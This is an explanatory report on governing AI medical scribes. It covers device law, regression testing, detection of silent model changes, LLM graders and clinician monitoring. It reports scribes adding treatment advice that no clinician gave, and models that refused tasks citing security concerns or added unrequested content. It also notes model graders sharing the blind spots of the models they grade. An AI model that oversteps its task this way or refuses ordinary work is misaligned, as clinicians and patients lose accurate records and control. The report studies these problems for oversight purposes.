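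### Why a disclaimer does not settle the matter

The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer, such as "not for diagnosis", as proof that a product is not a device if the vendor makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations. In its insights example, the product is still a device even though the interface displays a warning that the feature is "not intended to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment". The TGA also rejects disclaimers when a product includes features consistent with a medical device, even if nobody makes a medical claim.

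The vendor's description of a product still affects whether it counts as a medical device. The plain summariser stays outside the rules largely because its maker consistently describes it as a summariser and offers no other function. A clear statement of purpose helps when the product's features match it, but a disclaimer does not remove a feature that it contradicts. In the programme report, the MHRA calls disclaimers "passive controls" because they do not stop a language model from producing out-of-scope content.

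A product's name can also undermine a disclaimer. Workshop delegates advised against calling a non-clinical tool a "Clinical Companion" because the name implies a medical purpose.

### When the hospital writes the prompt

Suppose a hospital's IT team writes a template that ends every note with a differential diagnosis and installs it for 400 doctors. The vendor neither wrote nor advertised this function, and the doctors did not ask for it. The MHRA's scribe guidance covers misuse by users and features that manufacturers intend, but does not discuss a function that a customer builds on purpose.

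Liability for harm is separate from responsibility under device law. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "largely uncharted", with little case law. If nobody else can be held liable, a claim may fall on the NHS body that treated the patient, because it cannot delegate its duty of care. That body may be able to sue the supplier. NHS England advises hospitals to agree in their contracts what happens when they customise a scribe, for example with templates. A joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA says contracts should also let hospitals manage changes in functionality, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

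None of this establishes who the manufacturer of the new function is, though EU law comes closest. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the hospital could become the provider if its template changes Larkspur's intended purpose and makes it high-risk. The original vendor would then have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the original provider says about the system, so it is uncertain whether a customer's template changes that purpose.

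The EU's device regulation has a similar rule for anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market. That rule does not clearly cover Larkspur if it was not a device before the hospital changed it. The regulation also lets hospitals make devices for their own patients, but only under certain conditions. One is that no equivalent device on the market can meet those patients' needs, which would be hard to show if a vendor already sells a tested diagnostic tool.

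How a prompt is treated should probably depend on how many people it affects. A GP who types a request for one patient is exercising clinical judgement and can check the answer. A hospital that installs the same request as a template for 400 doctors has made a design decision, and it should test the result as a designer would. If the hospital shares the template with other hospitals, it starts to resemble a supplier. If Larkspur's vendor adds the template to a library for all its customers, the vendor itself is offering suggested diagnoses, which is hard to distinguish from the MHRA's insights example.

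## Testing a new version against the old one

Larkspur's vendor cannot tell what an update will do from the change it intended to make, so it has to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the resulting notes. Software engineers call a fixed collection of such cases a regression set. The set also needs cases in which the product should add nothing, because unrequested advice can pass an accuracy check if it is sound.

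### Building a regression set for function

Larkspur's invented set has 400 cases in four groups.

| Group | Cases | Example | Larkspur passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultations | 200 | Repeat prescription for hay fever | The note records what the GP and patient said |
| Tempting consultations | 100 | Dry cough in a patient on ramipril; the GP names no cause | The note suggests no cause or treatment |
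| Saved user prompts | 60 | "End with anything worth noting" | The note ends with something from the consultation, or with nothing |
| Instructions to decline | 40 | "Add a differential diagnosis" | It declines the addition and still writes the summary |

When a consultation contains something a doctor might want pointed out, the model may add its own opinion to the note. Each test case of this kind should have a matching one in which the GP gives the opinion herself, for example by saying "it could be the ramipril". Otherwise, a new version could pass by never mentioning ramipril. Instructions that the scribe should decline need matching cases too, because a scribe that refuses to write down a GP's own differential diagnosis has also failed.

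Zhou recommends building the test set from "golden" cases, which list the facts a good answer must contain, and from prompts that ask for forbidden things. The vendor should rerun the set whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or the way the product retrieves documents, or makes major changes to the documents themselves. The new text doesn't have to match the old, as long as it breaks none of the rules. Zhou also warns that a fixed list of forbidden requests becomes outdated, so testers should keep looking for new ways to make the product misbehave and add each one to the set.

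Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Hyperscribe's maker, describe a larger test set for the product in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. It has 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations with identifying details removed. To write a marking scheme for a case, a clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes, then listed weighted criteria for a good one. A language model used the scheme to score both notes three times, and the team accepted the scheme only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 schemes, 3,060 passed, and the team used 1,646, two for each case.

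The team can now score any number of versions without asking the clinicians again. The median score stayed at 83–84% over the first four versions, despite changes to prompts and structure, and rose to about 95% with the fifth, which used newer models. But every criterion begins with "Reward for" and carries a positive weight. A note that meets every criterion can therefore score 100% even if the model has added its own diagnosis, unless one of the criteria rewards leaving such additions out. Larkspur's vendor would need to write that criterion into every case where the model is likely to add a diagnosis.

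### Disagreement between two runs of the same version

Because outputs are partly random, two runs of an unchanged product will differ on some cases. If a version adds advice to a given case with probability *p*, the probability that two runs differ on that case is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 9.5% when *p* is 5%, and 50% when *p* is 50%.

Suppose Larkspur adds advice half the time in 10 of the 400 cases and behaves the same way every time in the other 390. Two runs of the same version will then differ on five cases on average, or 1.25% of the set. A vendor that ran each version once and found five differences would have no evidence of a change. The vendor therefore has to measure how often two runs of the old version differ before it looks at the new one.

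The vendor should also rerun the old version instead of relying on stored results, especially if it kept only the cases that the old version passed. On average, five of the ten unpredictable cases would have passed by luck and stayed in the set. About half of those would fail on a rerun of the same version, and the set would contain no earlier failures that could now pass and offset them, so an unchanged product would appear to have got worse. To avoid this, the vendor has to keep the failures in the set and rerun the old version before the provider retires the old model.

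Running each case several times also shows how often a product breaks a rule. Shah and colleagues generated ten notes per case for each version, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's.

### The drift statistic and the paired test

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the value of an AI system against its costs and risks, propose a simple measure of how much an update has changed:

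D = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces for it, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the old and new versions produce different types of outcome for the same request. The vendor estimates D as the share of requests in the regression set for which the types differ. For Larkspur, useful outcome types would be a plain summary, a summary with added advice, a refusal and an action such as drafting a prescription.

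D counts improvements as well as failures, so the vendor can use a high value to identify which cases to read, but it does not by itself mean the update is bad. D also misses changes of content within one outcome type, as Abbas and colleagues point out. If the old version wrote "consider an alternative to ramipril" and the new one writes "stop ramipril today", D does not change, because both are summaries with added advice. It also stays the same if both versions write a plain summary but the new one leaves out the ramipril. The vendor therefore has to score the content separately.

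In an invented example, the vendor marks each of the 400 notes as right or wrong. The new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 3 right that the old one got wrong. D is 15/400, or 3.75%, compared with 1.25% for two runs of the old version. The net loss is 9/400, or 2.25 percentage points.

The vendor can use an exact McNemar's test, which compares paired results, to check whether chance could explain the loss. The test excludes the 385 cases with the same result under both versions. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 15 would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more getting worse would then be 576/32,768, or about 1.8%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.035, which means that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3.5% of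 the time.

The pairing makes a big difference. If the old version got 382 cases right and the new one 373, a test for two unrelated sets of cases would give a p-value of about 0.17, and the vendor might dismiss the loss. The paired test also allows for noise between runs, which flips about as many cases from right to wrong as from wrong to right when nothing has changed.

The vendor still has to look at where the 12 new failures occurred. If nine are among the 100 tempting consultations and none of that group improved, Larkspur's score on the cases that test for a new function has fallen by nine points, while its overall score has fallen by only 2.25. A p-value also doesn't measure severity. One new failure in which Larkspur drafts a prescription could be more serious than the other 11 combined.

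### How many runs a rare output needs

If Larkspur produces no out-of-scope output in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 1%, because a product with that rate has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing none. The vendor needs about 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 1,000 runs on average.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent. Running 30 consultations ten times each is not equivalent to running 300 different ones. If none of the 30 involves a possible side effect, repeating them will not show whether Larkspur gives advice about side effects.

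Testing on tempting consultations lets the vendor find added advice with far fewer cases. Suppose Larkspur originally added advice to one note in 500, and all of those notes came from the 2% of consultations that are tempting. It would then have added advice to 10% of tempting consultations. In 300 everyday consultations, the vendor would expect to find 0.6 examples, so it would often find none. In 300 tempting ones, it would expect 30. The 10% rate would badly overstate how often GPs see such advice, so the vendor would also need to know how common tempting consultations are.

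Small changes in a rare function remain hard to measure. If an update raises Larkspur's rate from one in 500 to one in 20, the vendor has a 99% chance of seeing at least one example in 100 everyday consultations. But if the rate only doubles, to one in 250, the vendor needs roughly 12,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few vendors are likely to do that before every release, so a regression set can catch large jumps but will probably miss gradual increases.

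### Contracts and gates in *Test Before You Deploy*

Chishti and colleagues set out a procedure for this kind of testing, for companies that build software on a hosted model. The company first writes a "production contract", a list of rules for the model's output, each with a measurable threshold. It then sorts its test prompts by the risk they represent, runs each one several times, and records the model's name and the time. Finally, a "compatibility gate" compares the results for each risk with the contract. If any result falls short, the company reviews the update before adopting it, and may adapt its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback.

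In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its functional tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. Each risk has its own threshold, so a gain on one cannot hide a loss on another. The contract might allow a small drop in how completely Larkspur records medicines, but no increase in how often it records advice that nobody gave.

Their small trial on Claude models also showed changes that a single overall score could hide. When a prompt supplied incomplete data, Haiku 3.5 still produced the requested output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result, citing security concerns. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested information. In each case, a program that relied on the old format could fail, even if a person would find the newer answer reasonable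 or safer.

The evidence for the framework is thin. Chishti and colleagues describe examples but do not give pass rates for each model. They used Claude's web interface, which does not show exact version identifiers, and they chose their thresholds by intuition. They leave open how many runs are enough and how to tell whether a set of prompts covers the risks that matter.

A threshold of zero is a particular problem for random outputs. If the contract allows no added advice, the original Larkspur, which GPs already use and which adds advice to one note in 500, has a 55% chance of failing a single run of 400 everyday consultations. The vendor would do better to compare the new version's rate with the old one's and to reserve zero tolerance for outputs that a hard-coded limit can prevent, such as sending a prescription without a signature.

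### Grading by a second model

Running 400 cases ten times on each of two versions produces 8,000 notes. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, clinicians took an average of 600 seconds to grade an AI-written summary of patient records, and GPT-o3-mini took 22. At those speeds, clinicians would need more than 1,300 hours to grade Larkspur's notes, and the model would need about 49, or less if it graded several at once. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to use a second language model to grade the notes.

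On well-defined tasks, such graders often agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. GPT-o3-mini's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the clinicians', where 1 means perfect consistency. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and matched the physicians' verdict 93.1% of the time. Shah and colleagues also had a model write marking schemes. In their later experiments, ranking notes by the model's scheme and by a clinician's produced about as much agreement as ranking them by two clinicians' schemes. The model's schemes cost roughly a thousandth as much.

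How closely a model grader agrees with clinicians depends on what it is judging. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a model's ratings of answers to eye patients' questions with a senior ophthalmologist's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.788 for accuracy but only 0.436 for completeness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model graders with clinicians in which even the best grader reproduced the human ratings on only some of 11 criteria. Combining the graders into a jury helped only a little. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a jury of models can reliably replicate experts' judgement when checking facts in clinical summaries, perhaps because that task is much narrower.

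This is fairly good news for testing function, because "Does this note contain advice that nobody in the transcript gave?" is a narrow question about what is present in the note. Models seem to be worse at detecting what is absent, a weakness that a companion paper to *One note in three* calls "omission blindness". A model grader is therefore better suited to finding an added line about ramipril than to detecting that the ramipril is missing.

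The greater danger is that the grader misses the same problems as the model it grades. If both models learned in training that helpful assistants point out side effects, the grader may rate the added line as good note-taking. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four model graders on 50 answers to questions that lacked important information. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician in judging whether the answers showed appropriate uncertainty. Comparing the graders with one another would not have revealed this, since they all erred in the same direction.

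Using a grader from another company may help, but it can also change the result. In *One note in three*, two model families checked the same notes under the same strict instruction. One found errors in 27.8% of them and the other in 54.8%. If Larkspur's vendor switched graders between versions, the product's error rate could appear to halve or double even if the product hadn't changed. The vendor should grade both versions' notes with the same pinned grader and instructions, and regrade the old notes whenever the grader changes.

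Clinicians can then spend their time where the grader is least reliable. In the example with 12 new failures and 3 improvements, they would read all 15 changed cases, which takes two and a half hours at ten minutes each. They should also read a random sample of the notes that the grader passed under both versions, because these would include any errors it missed both times. If they read 60 such notes and find no unwanted advice, the grader could still be missing it in about 5% of all the notes it passed under both versions.

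### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

A vendor can run these tests only if it knows there is a new version. If a provider changes a hosted model without telling the vendor, the vendor first has to detect the change. Rerunning the full regression set every hour would be expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper tests that check only whether the model behind an address is still the same.

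*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of text. The tester repeatedly sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the hosted model and to a trusted reference, which can be a local copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The test lines up pairs of replies and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If replies from the two sources match each other less closely than replies from the same source, the models probably differ. Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11 as differing from the versions Meta had released.

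Asking a model what it is works much less well. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, cite *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) as finding that such questions do not detect changes in a model's size, version or number format. Their own method takes one reply from the hosted model to each prompt and ranks it among many replies from a local copy. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from low to high. The prompts look like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider cannot easily identify them and send them to the right model.

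Other methods need only a single token. Some services report log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of its top tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and watched for shifts in those numbers. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. No provider explained any of the changes to them. Only 23% of the services they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter reported log probabilities.

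*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by using prompts on which two tokens almost tie. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. When two tokens almost tie, the first token varies between runs, and even a tiny change to the model can make one of the two stop appearing. The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public changelog confirmed that one of these was a Mistral model being replaced with an entirely different one. The method works best at temperature zero, which newer Claude models do not offer.

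*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a broader sample of replies every few hours, converts them into numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them with a baseline. In controlled trials, the system detected a new model, version, number format or serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

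A provider may also change the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how unlikely each reply would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for differences such as temperature, and counts the replies that still look very unlikely. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the new test usually detected the substitution on short replies, while two earlier tests, by Gao and Zhu, never did under the same rules for false alarms. The new test was least reliable when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one setting it almost never detected the swap.

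The table compares the methods. "AUC" is the chance that a test scores a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported detection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole replies | Earlier replies or a local copy | Median of 77.4% of changes, at 10 replies per prompt | Under $1 per audit |
| Ranking replies | A local copy | Better than comparing whole replies in its developers' tests | One paid request per prompt |
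| Log probabilities | A service that reports them | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Near-tied prompts | Temperature at or near zero | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Repeated fingerprints | Ordinary access | Most changes at the next check | 800 short requests per check |
| Counting unlikely replies | A local copy and a graphics processor | At least 69% of 10% substitutions in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 per 200 requests |

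A vendor that rents Claude, GPT or Gemini has no local copy of the model, so it can only compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. This comparison will not reveal a fault already present in the baseline. It may also miss faults that affect very few requests. The misrouting at Anthropic in August 2025 began with 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, far below the lowest rate in the *API-TAIL* experiments, which was 5%.

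None of these tests shows what has changed for patients. A switch to different hardware that affects no notes can set off the same alarm as a new version that begins to advise on treatment, so the vendor has to run the regression set after each alarm. That becomes impractical if a service is always unstable. Leshin and colleagues found such instability with one provider of the model Kimi K2 in November 2025, when nearly every check raised an alarm.

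GP practices cannot run these tests, because they have no direct access to the model, but they can test the whole product. *One note in three* did this by playing the same recordings to two commercial scribes. A practice could record a few scripted consultations, including the woman with the dry cough, and play them to Larkspur several times after each announced update. Using 20 recordings would give a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of revealing a function that appears in 5% of notes, and a higher chance if the practice chose consultations likely to produce advice from the scribe.

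## Monitoring the product in daily use

A regression set covers only the situations its writers anticipated. In daily use, Larkspur also has to handle unusual patients, colleagues' saved prompts and unannounced model changes. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to reveal enough about generative AI by themselves. It recommends that developers track drift and stability and that the organisations adopting a product check how safely clinicians use it, both of which require good records.

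### What to record

A GP might find "consider an alternative to ramipril" in a month-old note and not remember saying it. To find out where the line came from, someone needs to know what the model received, what it returned and what the GP did with the draft. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs, system states and errors in a searchable form with synchronised times. A useful log for Larkspur would contain the following.

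| Record | What it helps to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time, product version, model name and version | Whether the line first appeared after an update | The vendor has to supply the versions |
| Version of the system prompt and output filter | Whether the vendor changed its own instructions | The vendor may keep the text secret, but a version number is enough |
| Template and saved prompt | Whether a user's standing request caused the line | The log can identify staff |
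| Typed instruction | Whether the GP asked for advice | It may contain patient details |
| Transcript | Whether the GP gave the advice aloud | It is very sensitive |
| Draft | What the product wrote | It contains health data |
| Signed note and review time | What the GP changed or accepted | Staff may see it as surveillance |

If the GP typed nothing, used the standard template and received the draft two days after the product switched models, the new model is the most likely cause. An unannounced update would not change the model's name, but the timestamps would still show when the advice began.

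The maker of Hyperscribe describes a log of this kind in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. When a practice switches on audit logging, the software stores the prompts, replies, timing and model configuration. One clinician complained that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Engineers traced such errors to a prompt with vague instructions about speakers, rewrote that prompt and changed the speech-recognition supplier.

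A full log is also a second copy of patients' private conversations. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, a practice can delete the audio and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Auditors will need that exception because they check notes against the transcript. But the guidance also suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes, so a practice that keeps recordings for audit would need to tell patients that it does. It would also have to give patients copies on request and make sure the vendor used their data only for their care.

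One workable compromise is to keep version numbers for every note, since these reveal nothing about patients, but to keep transcripts only for a random sample, and only until an auditor has read them. The software should choose the sample, and clinicians should not know which notes are in it. But if a patient complains six months later, the transcript will probably be gone.

### Signs of worse performance and signs of a new function

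*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists signals that a hospital can track, including IT support requests, near misses, unusual processing times and clusters of cases in which clinicians override the AI. It recommends reviewing these signals on a schedule and after incidents or software updates. Most of them point to mistakes or annoyed users, so finding new functions requires separate checks.

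*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes both kinds of problem in one clinic. The clinic's Dutch-language scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), a transcription error that any reader would notice. It also once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer history. Unless the patient was repeating an oncologist's advice, the scribe was performing a new function by recommending treatment.

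The most direct sign of one is therefore a diagnosis, test or treatment that appears in the draft but not in the transcript. Other signs can appear earlier, before anyone has found such a note:

- **New kinds of request.** GPs who used to type "make it shorter" start to type "what have I missed?" A practice can search its log for such phrases, or have a language model sort the requests by type, as Yeh and colleagues did at Duke.
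- **Shared prompts.** A saved prompt spreads from one GP to 30 in a month. Its popularity may mean that it does something the standard product does not.
- **User reviews.** *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* draws on clinicians' online posts. One praised a scribe that "now completes" the history, examination and "A&P", meaning the assessment and plan. The scribe may only be writing down what the clinician dictates, but a buyer who had been promised a summariser should check.
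- **New marketing claims.** The vendor's website changes from "writes your notes" to "supports your decisions". Such a claim can change the product's legal status, so the practices should keep dated copies of the vendor's main pages.

Several of these signs look beneficial. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants saw prompts about missed assessments, such as a patient's forensic history or risk, as a possible safety net. They may be right, but someone still has to test how well the scribe identifies missed assessments.

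### A control chart for a rare output

Suppose the Larkspur practices produce 10,000 notes a week, and clinicians compare a random 500 of them with their transcripts. Out-of-scope outputs normally appear in 0.2% of notes, so the clinicians expect to find one a week. A control chart plots the number they find each week against a limit that chance should rarely exceed. The usual limit is three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the average. For *n* notes and a normal rate of *p*, this is *np* + 3√(*np*(1 − *p*)):

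1 + 3 × √(500 × 0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 3.997

Four out-of-scope notes in a week therefore trigger the chart's alarm. If the rate rises to 1%, the chance of an alarm is about 74% in any given week and about 93% within two weeks.

The three-sigma rule assumes that results follow a bell curve, in which case chance would cause an alarm in about 0.13% of weeks, or once in 14 years. The true figure here is about 1.9%, or roughly once a year, because the weekly counts don't follow a symmetrical bell curve. They cannot fall below zero, and when the average is only one, they bunch up at zero, one and two, with a long tail of higher values. The lower limit is about −2, so the chart could never show an improvement.

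With such small counts, a trivial change in the size of the audit can also move the limit. If the clinicians read 510 notes instead of 500, the formula gives a limit of 4.05, so it takes five notes instead of four to trigger the alarm. The chance of catching a rise to 1% then drops from 74% to 58%. It is better to choose the threshold from exact probabilities, which the table gives for 500 notes a week.

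| Notes that trigger an alarm | False alarms at the normal 0.2% | Weeks in which it catches a rise to 0.4% | Weeks in which it catches a rise to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 5% | 56% |

No threshold reliably detects a doubling of the rate. The practices could combine results over several weeks, but they would then detect the change later.

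These figures also assume that each note is independent of the others, which is often untrue. If one GP saves a prompt that adds advice to half of her 100 weekly notes, the overall rate rises from 0.2% to about 0.7%, although nothing has changed for anyone else. A winter with many coughs could raise the rate too, by giving the model more chances to comment on ramipril. After an alarm, the auditors should first sort the notes by user, template and type of consultation. (If the cause turns out to be an update, the vendor may need to reverse it.)

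### What automatic screening costs

Reading 500 notes a week at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, more than two full-time jobs. The practices might instead use a second model to screen all 10,000 notes, so that clinicians read only the ones it flags.

Suppose the detector flags 90% of notes with out-of-scope outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the rest (its specificity). At the normal rate of 0.2%, 20 of the 10,000 notes contain such an output, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 ordinary notes, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

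Only 18 of the 118 flagged notes are real cases, but finding them takes about 20 hours of reading, while reading 500 random notes takes 83 hours and finds one. The larger count also makes the control chart more sensitive to change. With 18 confirmed cases expected each week, a three-sigma limit would catch a doubling of the rate in about 82% of weeks, compared with 14% for the random audit.

The practices should plot confirmed cases, though, and not flags, because a harmless change of wording can raise the number of flags more than a serious new function does. If the true rate rose fivefold to 1%, the number of flags would grow only from 118 to about 189. If an update changed only the style of the notes and the detector's specificity fell to 98%, the number would grow to about 218.

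Clinicians asked to confirm suspected errors may accept too many of them. In *One note in three*, two clinicians judged samples of suspected errors, mixed with candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected. One accepted 29 of 30 as genuine and the other all 16, including every rejected candidate. The auditors acknowledge that they cannot tell from this whether the errors were real or the clinicians tended to accept whatever was flagged. Larkspur's auditors should therefore mix some ordinary notes with the flagged ones, without marking which ones the detector chose.

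The two missed cases are harder to find because they are among the about 9,880 notes that the detector passed, and a random sample of 500 of those would usually contain neither. A vendor can estimate how much the detector misses by adding invented advice to test notes and counting how many the detector flags. The vendor should repeat this test after each update, because a new model may phrase its advice in ways that are new to the detector.

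### What clinicians report, and what they leave out

Collecting clinicians' comments takes less work than either kind of audit, because clinicians already read every note. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much can be learned from such comments. The study covered 50,123 outpatient encounters at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 470 physicians used the scribe Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025. Inside the app, physicians could type a comment about any note.

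Physicians commented on only 467 encounters, or 0.93%. These comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, one of whom wrote 151. Dai and colleagues used software to group comments with similar meanings, set aside 77 that did not concern safety and grouped the remaining 390 again. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. A smaller group included complaints that the assessment and plan contained issues nobody had discussed, which could be a sign of a new function.

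The researchers also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other scribes. Some praised the accuracy of the notes, while others described invented diagnoses, examination findings and medication recommendations. Dai and colleagues treat all this as evidence that safety problems exist, but not as a measure of how common they are. They point out that a physician may correct an error without reporting it.

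At this rate of commenting, feedback might reveal little about a problem like Larkspur's. If the scribe had added its own advice to 0.2% of the 50,123 notes, about 100 notes would have been affected. If physicians had commented on those notes as often as on the others, they would have left about one comment in 16 months. Even if 5% of notes had contained advice, physicians would have left about 23 comments on them, some of which would not have been about the advice.

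Welcome functions could be even harder to find. Much of what Dai and colleagues set aside was praise, which made sense in a search for safety problems. But a GP who likes the line about ramipril will probably write "very thorough" if she writes anything. Anyone looking for new functions has to read the compliments and feature requests as well as the complaints.

The same caution applies to feedback that improves over time. Hyperscribe's maker collected 107 feedback entries between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of entries in the first month to 30% in the last, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. The company attributes this to its fixes, and some complaints largely stopped after the relevant release. But the mix of comments does not measure how often errors occur, and a scribe that had started giving popular advice could produce the same shift. One of the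 company's fixes for notes with too much or too little detail was to let users write custom prompts, which also lets them add functions.

### What health systems measure in live use

Other health systems have asked clinicians to grade a set share of their notes instead of waiting for comments. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and graded 356 of them, or 4.7%. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated the harm each error could cause if uncorrected. Omissions were the most common concern, affecting 18% of the graded notes. The form had no category for sound suggestions that the physician had never made, so the grading could have missed a new function.

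*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit random samples of their own notes. It explains that independent checks are difficult because vendors keep the workings of their models private, so only the outputs can be measured.

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes how UW Health, a health system based in Wisconsin, monitored its scribe more closely. Professional coders checked whether the note supported each diagnosis code the clinician had entered. The share of codes with support fell from 79% to 35% after the scribe arrived. The main cause was a change in the note template rather than the model. The old template had automatically displayed the diagnoses a clinician entered for the visit, and the scribe's notes did not. A new template brought the share back to its earlier level within weeks. The coders spent almost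 600 hours on manual review, so UW Health developed a language model to choose which notes they should read.

UW Health also compared visits with and without the scribe over rolling two-week periods, which helps to separate the effect of an update from that of something that affects everyone, such as a busy month. It measured how often clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. A sudden change in any of these would prompt an investigation. But a scribe that began to suggest treatments might leave all three unchanged, or even improve them.

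*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues for organising monitoring around what a model can do, such as summarising, instead of around each product. This could help a hospital spot that three of its tools had started giving advice after the same model update. The hospital would still need to know what each tool is for, since advice that is normal in one may be out of scope in another.

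### Why clinician review weakens

All these systems depend on review by the clinician who signs the note, which can work well. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions are harder to spot than wrong statements, and that clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

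A GP with ten-minute appointments is unlikely to keep spending 4.5 minutes on every draft, particularly if most drafts are fine. She has reason to read faster after each good note, and she usually doesn't find out when she misses an error. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports a discussion of a tool for summarising patient records, in which delegates expected the same decline in review. They blamed the combination of product, workload and setting rather than careless individuals, and wanted manufacturers to design products that support real review.

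A better product can therefore let more errors through. Suppose Larkspur adds unwanted advice to 5% of drafts and GPs remove 90% of it, so that 0.5% of signed notes still contain some. The vendor then cuts the rate to 1%, but the GPs relax and remove only 40%. Now 0.6% of signed notes contain unwanted advice, although the drafts are five times better. (These figures are invented.)

Monitoring how carefully people read is difficult, because most of the available signs have both a good and a bad explanation.

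| Sign | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPs approve drafts faster | Drafts need fewer corrections | GPs skim them |
| GPs make fewer edits | The product is more accurate | GPs miss errors, or accept advice they did not give |
| GPs send fewer comments | The vendor has fixed the problems | GPs have given up reporting them |
| Notes get longer | They capture more of the consultation | The product adds material of its own |

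Delegates at the MHRA workshop suggested tracking review times and feedback rates, but warned that many other things affect both measures. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from a US coalition on AI in healthcare, similarly treats the length of notes as a warning sign and not as proof of quality.

Even a clear fall in revisions does not show whether drafts have improved or reviewers have become less careful, but it is easily read as reassuring. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians started using an AI writing tool, and suggests that the tool did not add to supervisors' workload or harm the documentation. Revisions also fell in the comparison group, from 1.27 to 1.23, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

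Counting edits also doesn't show what people changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticises scores that measure only how similar two versions of a note are. Deleting "consider an alternative to ramipril" and correcting a few typing errors could produce the same score. Editing habits also vary between specialties and individuals, so comparing a GP's edits with her own earlier ones is more informative than comparing them with a colleague's.

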